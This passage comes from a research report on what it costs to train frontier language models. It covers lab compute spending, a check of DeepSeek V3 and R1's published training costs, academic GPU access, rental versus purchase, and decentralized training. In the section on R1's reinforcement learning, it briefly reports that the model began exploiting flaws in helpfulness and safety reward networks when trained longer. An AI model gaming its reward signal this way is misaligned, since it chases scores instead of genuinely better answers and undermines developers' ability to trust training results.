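| Compute for serving customers | $2.7 billion (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff | $2.9 billion, including other costs (30%) | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |
| Other | included above | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) |

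The Anthropic column is the least certain, because Epoch AI worked it out from press reports of the company's projections near the end of the year. At both Chinese companies, staff cost a little over a third as much as development compute.

A small group can estimate its staff costs more directly. Employing thirty people for a year and a half at the median of $330,000 a year costs about $15 million, nearly as much as the final run in the example. Universities pay much less, which lowers the bill but makes it harder to hire people who have trained large models.

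### What the large labs spend

Anthropic's documents for its planned share offering contain the best recent figures for a large lab. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier. Most of this went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). R&D World puts Anthropic's total R&D spending for the half-year, including costs such as staff, at $9.74 billion. That is more than the entire compute bill, so at least about $800 million of it paid for something other than compute.

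These numbers allow a rough check on the 9.6% estimated for OpenAI. If more than half of the $8.9 billion was for development, Anthropic spent at least $4.5 billion on it in six months. Under the previous section's assumptions, a 10^26 FLOP run, which is larger than most of its 2026 models needed, would cost between $220 million and $500 million, or at most 5% to 11% of the half-year's development compute. The company finished several models in 2026, so its final runs together may have taken a larger share. If many of those models came from the same pretraining run, that share would be smaller than the number of releases suggests.

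Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure reached $9.9 billion in the third quarter, more than in the first two quarters combined. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) reports that this was 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter. At that rate, Anthropic spends $19 million about every four hours.

Comparable figures for OpenAI are less complete. The journalist Ed Zitron made its 2025 accounts public, and the *Financial Times* verified them. They show costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic spent just under $19 billion in the first nine months. The gap may be closing, since compute spending is growing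 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

Large labs also have to contract for chips years before they use them. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. This is more than 22 years of spending at the third quarter's rate. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) observes that the largest labs are planning infrastructure that costs far more than their current profits. If demand falls short, these labs may have to keep paying for chips they don't need.

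Contracting for too little compute is also expensive. About half of Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter, $5.0 billion, was for short-term compute. The company told investors that this costs significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts, and it made an operating loss that quarter partly as a result.

A small group faces the same choice when it decides how long to rent. Suppose an H100 costs $2 an hour with a one-year commitment and $2.74 at short notice. A full year at the lower price costs as much as 266 days at the higher one, so the commitment saves money only if the group keeps the chips busy for more than 73% of the year. A team with a 100-day final run and few other experiments planned would spend less by renting at short notice.

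## Checking a low-cost claim: DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025

The best-known claim that a small team can train a leading model cheaply concerns DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China. The claim is also one of the easiest to check, because DeepSeek published figures for the chips, hours, parameters and tokens involved. The arithmetic is correct, but the published cost covers much less than many news reports implied.

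### Two models and one figure

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose mixture-of-experts model, on December 26, 2024. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. R1 followed in January 2025. DeepSeek's researchers made it by training V3's base model further, mostly by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. Anyone can download the weights of both models.

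DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours, or $5.576 million at $2 an hour. Its January paper on R1 gave no cost. Many reports, including TechSpot's, nevertheless gave V3's figure as the cost of R1.

Technology stocks fell sharply on January 27, and McKenna (2025) reported on the fall as it happened in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*, Nvidia's shares closed nearly 17% down, the largest one-day loss of market value for any company. Arm, Broadcom and Oracle each fell by more than 10%.

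V3's cost had been public for a month by then, but R1 had since become popular. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), who analyse the chip industry for SemiAnalysis, wrote that week in *DeepSeek Debates* that DeepSeek had more daily traffic than Claude or Gemini. Investors worried that Nvidia would sell fewer chips if good models needed few of them. Patel and colleagues thought the opposite more likely, because demand for the new models was already affecting H100 prices. The rise in GPU rents in 2026 suggests they were right.

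In September 2025, *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper that gave R1's training cost as $294,000. A Reuters story carried by CTV News set this figure beside a 2023 remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that "foundational model training" had cost "much more" than $100 million. But the $294,000 covered only turning V3's base model into R1, so a fair comparison has to include the cost of V3. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* includes it in the text, though the subheading puts the price of R1 at $300,000.

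### How good the models were

V3's low cost is remarkable only if the model is good. It ranked in the top ten on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. According to *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, in the newsletter Interconnects, V3 also beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 on several very hard math and coding tests. Interconnects is written by a member of the Olmo team, who used V3 for a week and found it very capable, although its post-training seemed shallow.

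Patel and colleagues accept that R1 matched the reasoning ability of o1, which OpenAI had announced only about four months earlier. They add that R1 was worse than o1 in many other respects, and that DeepSeek left out tests on which R1 did not lead. OpenAI had already shown much better results from o3, o1's successor. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, released a month before R1, beat it on the three tests for which Google published scores.

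The R1 scores may also be somewhat inflated, because the training data may have included paraphrased test questions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the team removed any training text that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question, but this would not catch a paraphrase. The paper says that results on tests released before 2024 may be affected.

R1 was therefore close to the best released models in mathematics and coding, but behind the best results OpenAI had announced. V3 also came out seven months after GPT-4o. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer matching GPT-4o seven months later would need less than half as much compute, even without unusual skill.

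### Recomputing V3's $5.6 million

DeepSeek's dollar figure is 2.788 million GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. At $2.74 an hour, the rental price of an H100 in October 2026, the same GPU-hours would cost $7.6 million.

To check whether the hours themselves are believable, we can compare them with the arithmetic that the model needed. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

- 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP
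- Pretraining took 2.664 million of the GPU-hours. At the H800's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, the chips could have performed 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in that time.
- 3.3 ÷ 9.5 ≈ 35% utilisation

This utilisation is slightly above the 30% that the Olmo team reached and at the top of the range that Denain and Wu assume for this chip, so it is good but plausible. If DeepSeek had claimed to do the same training in 1 million GPU-hours, utilisation would have had to exceed 90%, and we could have rejected the claim.

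A later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), allows a second check. It reports that their cluster of 2,048 H800s processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours, within about 0.1% of the reported figure. The engineers also count 250 billion FLOP per token, rather than the 222 billion the formula gives, because they include the arithmetic that compares tokens with one another. Their count brings the total to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP and utilisation to 39%, which matches the 38.9% they measured.

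DeepSeek is the only source for all of these inputs, including the tokens and the hours, except the parameter count, which outsiders can check in the published weights. If the run had taken twice as long, utilisation would have been about 17%, which is low but possible. The check therefore shows that the claim is plausible and consistent, but it can't confirm the exact figure. Epoch AI examined the accusation that DeepSeek had misrepresented its training cost and found it implausible. Even at twice the claimed cost, V3 would have cost about $11 million to train.

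### Recomputing R1's $294,000

R1's costs appear in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of the paper. Adding them to V3's costs gives the total published cost.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| V3 later stages, including post-training | 124,000 | $0.25 million |
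| R1-Zero, a first reasoning model | 101,000 | $0.20 million |
| Creating example answers for R1 | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| R1 | 41,000 | $0.08 million |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5.87 million |

DeepSeek trained R1 on 512 chips, though some accounts say 648. The supplement gives the number as "64*8", and the asterisk probably went missing when someone copied the text. R1-Zero took about 198 hours, which on 512 chips comes to the reported total of 101,000 GPU-hours. On 648 chips, it would come to 128,000. R1 took about another 80 hours on the same 512 chips.

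The reported 101,000 GPU-hours also appear to be enough for R1-Zero. It generated 5.3 million answers in training, 512 at each of 10,400 steps. DeepSeek allowed very long answers, and if they averaged 8,000 tokens, the model generated about 43 billion tokens. At 2 FLOP per active parameter to generate each token and 6 to train on it, the total is about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. R1-Zero therefore used 0.4% as much compute as V3's pretraining but 3.8% as many GPU-hours. This implies utilisation of 3% to 4%, within the 1% to 10% range that Denain and Wu give for reinforcement learning in their appendix. Even if the answers were twice as long as assumed, the reported hours would not look too low.

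In January 2025, before DeepSeek published these numbers, Patel and colleagues suspected that the company had left out R1's compute on purpose. They argued that reinforcement learning and the synthetic data for it must have taken considerable compute, and that disclosing the amount would show that DeepSeek had more GPUs than it admitted. If the published hours are right, Patel and colleagues overestimated the compute used for this stage, though not the number of chips the company had.

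### Where the savings came from

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the best open-weight model before V3, took 30.8 million GPU-hours to train, 11 times V3's total. Tom's Hardware repeated the claim that DeepSeek had cut hardware costs elevenfold, which probably came from this ratio.

#### Sparse experts

Nearly all of this elevenfold gap comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token. V3 uses only 5.5% of its parameters for each token, because it sends the token to eight experts chosen by a router and one expert shared by all tokens. Zhao and colleagues put training compute at 2,448 billion FLOP per token for Llama and 250 billion for V3, a ratio of 9.8. Meta trained Llama on a similar amount of text, about 15 trillion tokens, so training data explains little of the gap.

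The comparison with Llama overstates DeepSeek's advantage, because Llama's design required a lot of compute even by 2024 standards. Mistral had released a mixture-of-experts model a year before V3. Qwen 2.5 72B, which like Llama uses all its parameters, requires 394 billion FLOP per token, only 1.6 times as much as V3.

A sparse model saves money only if the chips stay busy, and the H800's slow links made this harder for DeepSeek than for most developers. DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own communication software and scheduled the work so that chips could calculate while data was in transit. In Zhao and colleagues' timings, the chips still waited for about 2 seconds of each 20-second training step. According to Patel and colleagues, DeepSeek also found a way to spread tokens evenly among the experts without making the model worse.

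#### Compressed attention memory

To generate a token, a model compares it with all the earlier ones, using sets of numbers called keys and values that it keeps in memory for every token so far. For long texts, these take up so much memory that the chip spends more time fetching data than calculating.

DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, stores one short list of numbers per token in place of the full keys and values, which V3 learns to compress during training. V3 needs 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. For an answer of 32,768 tokens, the maximum length in most of R1's training, that is 2.3 gigabytes for V3 and 17 for Llama.

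Pretraining gains little from this, because it does not generate text one token at a time. The savings come in serving customers and in reinforcement learning, where a chip with more free memory can work on more answers at once. Patel and colleagues report that developing the technique took a team several months, as well as GPU time that V3's published cost does not include.

#### 8-bit arithmetic

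DeepSeek did much of V3's training arithmetic in 8 bits, which halves the memory each number takes. This made training faster, but less than twice as fast, because some of the work still needed more precision. Interconnects lists this among V3's noteworthy improvements, while Patel and colleagues point out that leading American labs had trained in 8 bits for some time.

V3 also learns to predict more than one token ahead, using a small extra module. According to Patel and colleagues, this improves the model without requiring more training text, and developers can remove the module after training.

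#### Reinforcement learning with automatic checking

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on mathematics, coding and logic problems whose answers a program could check. The model received a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a reward for setting out its reasoning in the required format. DeepSeek therefore did not have to pay people to write out solutions or train a second neural network to judge the answers. Training such a network takes compute, and the first model can learn to get high scores from it without giving better answers.

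The usual method of reinforcement learning for language models, called PPO, needs another network, the value model, to estimate how good an answer is likely to be. This network is generally about as large as the model in training, so for V3 it could have meant hundreds of billions of additional parameters. DeepSeek used its own method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without it. The model answers each question 16 times, and the program compares each answer with the rest of the group:

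Advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, leaving aside the reward for format. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the reasoning in the right answers more probable and the reasoning in the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the group provides no signal, so training needs problems that the model solves some of the time but not every time.

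DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on a small model with 2.4 billion active parameters. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the default setting, but nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantage is therefore that it needs less memory, compute and tuning.

During this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The training cost $202,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from V3's base model, fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples, and then alternated between reinforcement learning and further fine-tuning. In the last stage, DeepSeek also used networks trained to score helpfulness and safety, but only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because with more steps the model began to exploit flaws in the scoring.

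R1's cheap reinforcement learning stage depended on V3's training, which accounts for 95% of the combined cost. According to the *Nature* supplement, V3's pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, so the base model could already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could select the good ones. A weaker base model would produce fewer correct solutions to learn from.

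### What the figures leave out

DeepSeek's V3 report, as quoted by Interconnects, states that the $5.576 million figure covers only the model's official training and excludes earlier research and experiments on "architectures, algorithms, or data". Most of the confusion arose when others repeated the number without this qualification.

Experiments are probably the largest compute cost missing from DeepSeek's figure. Interconnects estimates that the experiments for V3's pretraining took two to four times as much compute as the final run, which would add $11 million to $22 million. Post-training also needs many trials. The Allen Institute fine-tuned about 1,000 models to find the recipe for its Tülu 3 models, and a figure like DeepSeek's would include only one of those runs.

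The $294,000 figure for R1 leaves out similar work. DeepSeek first tried its method on a model with about 30 billion parameters, using older A100 chips, but the cost table lists only H800 hours. The figure probably also excludes training the networks that scored helpfulness and safety, because the two reinforcement learning runs and the creation of example answers account for all the listed hours. It also leaves out pay for the people who rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style and checked the results.

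R1 started from V3's base model, and V3's post-training used text generated by an earlier DeepSeek reasoning model. Neither model's reported cost includes the cost of developing that earlier model.

Another way to estimate the total is to use the share of development compute that other companies spent on final training runs. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai would put DeepSeek's development compute at $26 million to $61 million. This is probably too low for the company as a whole, because it leaves out the final runs of other models DeepSeek released in 2024. It also excludes salaries, data and the cost of serving users.

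### DeepSeek's chips, money and staff

High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI for trading, created DeepSeek in May 2023 and has funded it since. According to Patel and colleagues, outside investors had little interest in AI at the time. Because its funding has come from High-Flyer, DeepSeek has no published accounts like those of MiniMax and Z.ai, and most of what outsiders know about its resources comes from estimates.

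| Item | Figure | Source and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs used for V3 | 2,048 H800s | DeepSeek's papers, consistent with the reported hours |
| GPUs used for R1 | 512 H800s | DeepSeek's papers, consistent with the reported hours |
| A100s | 10,000, bought in 2021 | Patel and colleagues; DeepSeek has confirmed using A100s but not the number |
| Newer Nvidia GPUs (H100, H800, H20) | About 50,000, shared with High-Flyer | Patel and colleagues' estimate |
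| Spending on servers | About $1.6 billion | Patel and colleagues' estimate |
| Cost of operating them | $944 million | Patel and colleagues' estimate |
| Staff | About 150 | Patel and colleagues' estimate; V3's report has 139 technical authors |
| Cost of one year's operations | About $500 million | Interconnects' rough estimate |

The staff figure is the best supported of the estimates, because the number of listed authors is close to it. The chip figure is much weaker. Patel and colleagues present it as their belief and refer readers to a model of chip shipments that they sell. The figure is also easy to misread because it combines different kinds of chip. They thought that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and that the rest were other versions such as the H20, which suits serving users better than the H800 or H100 does. The chips were not all in one place, and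 High-Flyer needed some for trading.

Other sources give different figures for both chips and spending. Interconnects cites estimates of 20,000 to 50,000 "A100 equivalents". Since an H100 has the computing power of several A100s, even the top of that range is far below 50,000 H100s. OODA Loop's summary of the report by Patel and colleagues puts server spending at about $1.3 billion instead of $1.6 billion. The safer conclusion is that DeepSeek had access to tens of thousands of GPUs and had spent hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

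US officials and Nvidia also disagree about which chips DeepSeek has. The officials told Reuters in June 2025 that it had "large volumes" of H100s, obtained after American export controls banned their sale to China. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. The dispute matters for export controls but has little effect on the cost of V3. The two chips calculate at the same speed, so training on H100s would have taken about the same number of hours, or slightly fewer because of their faster links between chips.

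DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 GPUs, though its engineers say they wanted a larger cluster. Zhao and colleagues designed a network that could connect 16,384 GPUs but installed just over 2,000, which they attribute to "policy and regulatory constraints".

If Patel and colleagues are right about the 20,000 H800s and H100s, those chips alone provide 175 million GPU-hours a year. The published runs for V3 and R1 used 1.7% of that. A company with this much spare capacity can test ideas, repeat failed runs and keep several projects going, and the cost of a final run would include none of that work.

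### Whether DeepSeek trained on rivals' outputs

R1 would also have been cheaper to develop if DeepSeek had trained it on a better model's answers. Media reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers thought it had done so. Patel and colleagues wrote that some of DeepSeek's data seemed to come from OpenAI's models, but they did not present their evidence. OpenAI's terms forbid competitors from training on its models' outputs.

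The accusation is hard to test because by 2024 the web contained a lot of text written by ChatGPT. A model trained on web pages will learn from some of that text even if its developer never uses OpenAI's service, and it may then imitate ChatGPT's style. A resemblance to ChatGPT is therefore weak evidence for the accusation.

DeepSeek's researchers answered the accusation during *Nature*'s peer review of the R1 paper. They told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that V3's base model had learned from web pages that included AI-generated text. According to the *Nature* supplement, the pretraining data consisted of ordinary web pages and e-books, some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", and DeepSeek did not deliberately add synthetic data from OpenAI in the last phase of pretraining.

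Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that this rebuttal was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not completely rule out that R1 had trained on OpenAI's examples. But other labs' attempts to replicate DeepSeek's method suggested to him that it worked well enough without those examples.

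The replications are good evidence that DeepSeek did not need to copy OpenAI's reasoning, but they cannot show that it didn't. Only the training data could show that, and DeepSeek has not published it. The question matters less for R1's cost, because the published GPU-hours would be the same either way. If DeepSeek did copy, however, it did less of the development work itself, and a group without access to a stronger model's answers should expect to spend more.

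Even by DeepSeek's own account, V3 benefited from other companies' spending. Its pretraining data included web pages containing answers from models that OpenAI had paid to develop, and DeepSeek got those answers for free. Any developer that trains on recent web pages, including a small research group, has the same advantage.

### What another group could repeat

The episode is strong evidence that the final training run for a near-frontier model could cost about $6 million at the end of 2024. It also shows that the technical team can be fairly small. V3 had 139 technical authors, about half as many as GPT-4's 284 contributors. A well-funded start-up or a national research centre could rent a cluster of 2,048 GPUs, the size used to train V3.

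The DeepSeek case is much weaker evidence about starting from nothing. DeepSeek was about a year and a half old when it released V3, but High-Flyer had been running large clusters since before 2021. DeepSeek had also already developed two of V3's main features, its expert design and its compressed attention, for the previous model, V2. The staff knew how to keep 2,048 chips busy for 54 days. A new team would need to learn this, and each day lost to a mistake on a cluster of that size would cost about $98,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

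At the late-2026 price of $2.74 per GPU-hour, a group training a similar model would spend $8 million on the final runs for V3 and R1. Running as many experiments as Interconnects estimates DeepSeek ran would add $15 million to $31 million. Thirty staff for a year and a half, as in the earlier example, would add another $15 million. The total is about $38 million to $54 million, or roughly seven to ten times the famous figure. This assumes the group can rent chips only when it needs them. Buying 2,048 GPUs at $40,000 each, including servers and network, would cost $82 million. The network alone would account for about $9 million of that, based on Zhao and colleagues' costing, which is more than the rental price of the whole V3 run.

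The group should be able to save on experiments, because DeepSeek described its methods in detail. Interconnects argues that if DeepSeek had also released its data and training code, anyone could repeat the run for $5.5 million. Without them, the group has to collect and filter trillions of tokens and rewrite much of the software. It can avoid most of this work by starting from the published weights, and many groups have since produced cheap imitations of R1 this way.

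Patel and colleagues expected DeepSeek's quick success with R1 to be hard to repeat. Training models to reason was a new method in 2024, so small amounts of compute brought large gains. They predicted that catching up would take longer once the large labs spent more on it. DeepSeek later increased its own relative spending on post-training. It reported a post-training budget for V3.2, released in December 2025, of more than 10% of the pretraining cost, while R1's published hours had come to 5.5% of V3's.

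## Getting enough chips: universities, public computers, rental and pooling

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 GPUs, and the Olmo team used up to 1,024. A typical academic researcher can use about four GPUs, according to *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 50 AI researchers at 35 institutions.

### What academics have

In a survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, most respondents could use their GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped respondents could use 4 GPUs for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10% had access to H100s, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. These percentages are rough, because the survey recruited people by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, and most respondents were PhD students. It also asked what one person or project could use, which can be far less than the university owns.

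Published research shows a similar pattern. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs, and a few very large projects raised the mean to 46, but only about 17% of papers gave a number. Among papers that could be checked against the first author's own account, 46% had used more GPUs than they stated. The true median may therefore be higher, though most surveyed authors also reported using between one and eight.

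Four GPUs are enough to pretrain a small model. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated from short timed tests that four A100s could train Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, in 18 days, compared with 41 days using default software settings. The 6.9-billion-parameter version would take 170 days on the same four chips. Four H100s at 35% utilisation would need 229 years to perform 10^25 FLOP.

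Epoch AI identified no notable AI model from academia in 2024, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026). Industry produced nearly 90% of that year's notable models. Allen and Taufer still relied on the 2024 survey in November 2026, so it is hard to tell how much access has improved since. Research money has become more concentrated. In the latest year of data, annual research spending rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million at the 90th percentile of US computing departments, but barely changed at the 25th. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, a 100-day run on 4,000 H100s costs $26 million, which is more than half of the $45.5 million that has to cover all of a department's research.

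A group that needs more than a few GPUs has four main routes:

| Route | Chips one project can expect | Who pays | Typical wait | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University cluster | 1–8, occasionally hundreds | The university | Hours to days per job | Shared queue, often no fast links between servers |
| Public supercomputer | Hundreds to a few thousand, for a limited time | The government | Weeks to months | Competitive application, fixed number of hours |
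| Commercial rental | As many as it can afford and find | The group | Minutes for one server, possibly months for thousands of chips | Prepayment or a long commitment |
| Pooling over the internet | Tens to hundreds | The contributors, or a sponsor who rewards them | However long recruiting takes | Special software, some loss of efficiency |

### University and public clusters

The largest academic and public machines have far more chips than the surveys suggest. The table uses the sizes their operators have announced. All the machines use H100s or GH200s, whose GPUs are about equally fast, so each machine needs about 8 million GPU-hours for 10^25 FLOP at 35% utilisation.

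| Machine | GPUs | Time for 10^25 FLOP, whole machine | Time with a tenth of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marlowe, Stanford University | 248 | 3.7 years | 37 years |
| Princeton University's H100 cluster | 300 | 3.1 years | 31 years |
| Vista, University of Texas at Austin | 600 | 1.5 years | 15 years |
| Isambard-AI, University of Bristol, UK | 5,448 | 61 days | 1.7 years |
| Alps, Switzerland | about 10,000 | 33 days | 11 months |
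| JUPITER, Jülich, Germany | about 24,000 | 14 days | 4.6 months |

No university cluster in the table could finish a 10^25 FLOP run in a reasonable time. The three European machines could, but they serve many users, including climate scientists and physicists, and their operators would not reserve one for months to train a single language model.

Past awards give a better idea of what a project can get. The Swiss AI Initiative, a programme with many projects at several institutions, started with about 10 million GPU-hours on Alps. That is roughly a tenth of the machine's yearly capacity and enough for 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in total. A single project can use much more of the machine for short periods. The Swiss model Apertus, for example, trained on up to 4,096 chips. In 2024, the EU's Large AI Grand Challenge divided 8 million GPU-hours among four companies. An equal share of two million hours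 would provide about 8 × 10^23 FLOP on A100s, the older chips in the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. A project that wins a national or European competition can therefore plan for roughly 10^24 FLOP, or several times that if its government treats the model as a national priority.

The United States spreads its public computing over many more projects. The National Science Foundation's ACCESS programme approves small requests quickly and sends large ones to competitive review. The pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers computing time and other resources, supported about 900 teams and educators in two and a half years. Allen and Taufer point out that both programmes are in transition. The award that funds ACCESS ends in 2027, and the NAIRR Operations Center, created in September 2026 with $35 million, is still working out how a permanent resource will operate.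 A team hoping to start a long run in 2027 can't yet know what terms it will get.

On a university's own cluster, the links between servers can matter more than the number of chips. In the 2024 survey, 41% of respondents had no support for jobs that run on several servers. One said this made it hard to fit models above about 7 billion parameters. Waiting times also make long runs difficult. Some respondents waited two to three days for GPUs, and longer before conference deadlines.

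### Renting or buying 4,000 GPUs

A group with money can avoid the queue by renting. Advertised prices vary too much for an average to be of much use in a budget. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* gives a range of about $2 to $12 per H100-hour on demand, with lower prices for chips that the provider can take back at short notice. Sarı reports a median of $1.60 for a group of chips that includes the H100 and cheaper chips such as the A100 and L40S. The $2.74 from completed rentals remains the best planning figure.

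Thousands of connected chips are also harder to find than a single server. Rallies' *H100 GPU Rental Rates Surge 40% to $2.35/Hour* reports that existing customers were holding on to their H100s and that waits for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stretched to mid-2026. Rallies is an investor news feed, so this is weak evidence on its own, but it fits the shortage SemiAnalysis described.

The minimum rental term depends on the provider and the size of the order. In 2025, Amazon sold prepaid blocks of up to 64 servers (512 H100s) for one day to about six months. A run on 4,000 GPUs would need eight blocks, which might not share a fast network. Larger orders usually require negotiation. SemiAnalysis tracks the price of one-year H100 contracts, so a year is a sensible assumption for the minimum term. If a group needs 4,000 H100s for 100 days but has to rent them for a year at $2.74 per GPU-hour,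 its bill rises from $26 million to $96 million unless it can sublet them.

*The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) uses a purchase price of $33,000 per H100, plus 30% for the rest of the server and the network. At that price, 4,000 H100s cost $172 million, close to the $160 million assumed earlier for the same cluster. Brazil's 16% import duty raises the total there to $199 million.

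Whether buying is cheaper depends mainly on how long the chips are in use and what they are worth afterwards. The table assumes electricity at $100 per megawatt-hour and the depreciation rate that Cottier and colleagues used, about 28% in the first year.

| Period of continuous use | Rent at $2.74 | Buy, then resell at the depreciated value | Buy, with no resale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | $26 million | $15 million | $172 million |
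| 1 year | $96 million | $50 million | $175 million |
| 2 years | $192 million | $88 million | $178 million |

If the chips are not resold, buying becomes cheaper than renting after about 22 months. These figures leave out the building, repairs and operating staff, which would push that date back. A start-up that needs only one training run is better off renting, because buying would mean raising $172 million first and then finding a buyer for thousands of used chips. A university is better suited to owning chips, because its hundreds of users can keep them busy for years. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of a server with eight A100s, which cost under $200,000 to buy but about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years.

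A buyer also needs a site with enough power. With cooling, 4,000 H100s draw about 3.6 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers. Malagon and colleagues studied sites in Mexico and Brazil and put the practical limit for a university zone or urban industrial park, without extra permits or upgrades, at about 1 megawatt.

Some groups train on donated chips. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes the largest recent case. Marin is an open research project that began at Stanford, and its full-time engineers work for Open Athena, a non-profit. Its earlier models ran on chips donated by Google. For the new run, the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and his wife Lori provided computing time. The model is a mixture-of-experts with 23 billion active parameters, and training it on 18 trillion tokens takes 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more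 than twice Olmo 3's main phase and about three-quarters of DeepSeek V3's pretraining. Open Athena scheduled pretraining to end on December 1, 2026, about three months after the launch. Finishing in that time takes the equivalent of about 900 H100s at 35% utilisation, which would cost $5.5 million to rent. A donor can evidently bring an academic project close to DeepSeek's scale, but few projects will find such a donor.

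### How pooled training cuts communication

Pooling combines chips at many sites, none of which has enough for the whole training run. Chips in a data centre exchange updates after every step, but home internet connections are far too slow for that. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that at an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, one exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek V3 would take about 8 days, and the training run about 5,000 years.

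One remedy is to exchange updates less often. In DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites then average their changes. Its inventors trained with up to 500 steps between exchanges and only a small loss of quality. But the loss grows with the number of sites. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. A simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single data centre for the same result.

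Sites can also send less in each exchange. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each site splits its changes to the model into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each of those takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block takes 896 bits instead of the 131,072 needed to send every number at 32 bits, a 146-fold reduction. Each site stores what it did not send and adds most of it to the next round, so small changes that are repeatedly in the same direction add up and are eventually sent. Because the sites exchange updates only once every 30 steps, total traffic is about 4,400 times lower than if they sent every number in full at every step.

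Both methods require every site to hold the whole model, so home computers can't be used to train large ones. The alternative is to split the model, so that each computer holds a few layers and passes its results to the next. This creates more traffic, because every batch of text has to cross the internet several times on its way through the model. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) made this workable by redesigning the model to cut the data passing between computers about a hundredfold.

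Sites also fail or fall behind. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) presents a version in which each cluster trains at its own pace and a central program merges the updates as they arrive. In tests on ordinary and mixture-of-experts models, it performed comparably to standard training even when hardware kept failing. This would suit a consortium with a few medium-sized clusters better than a crowd of volunteers.

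### What pooled runs have achieved

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Share of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 0.6% |
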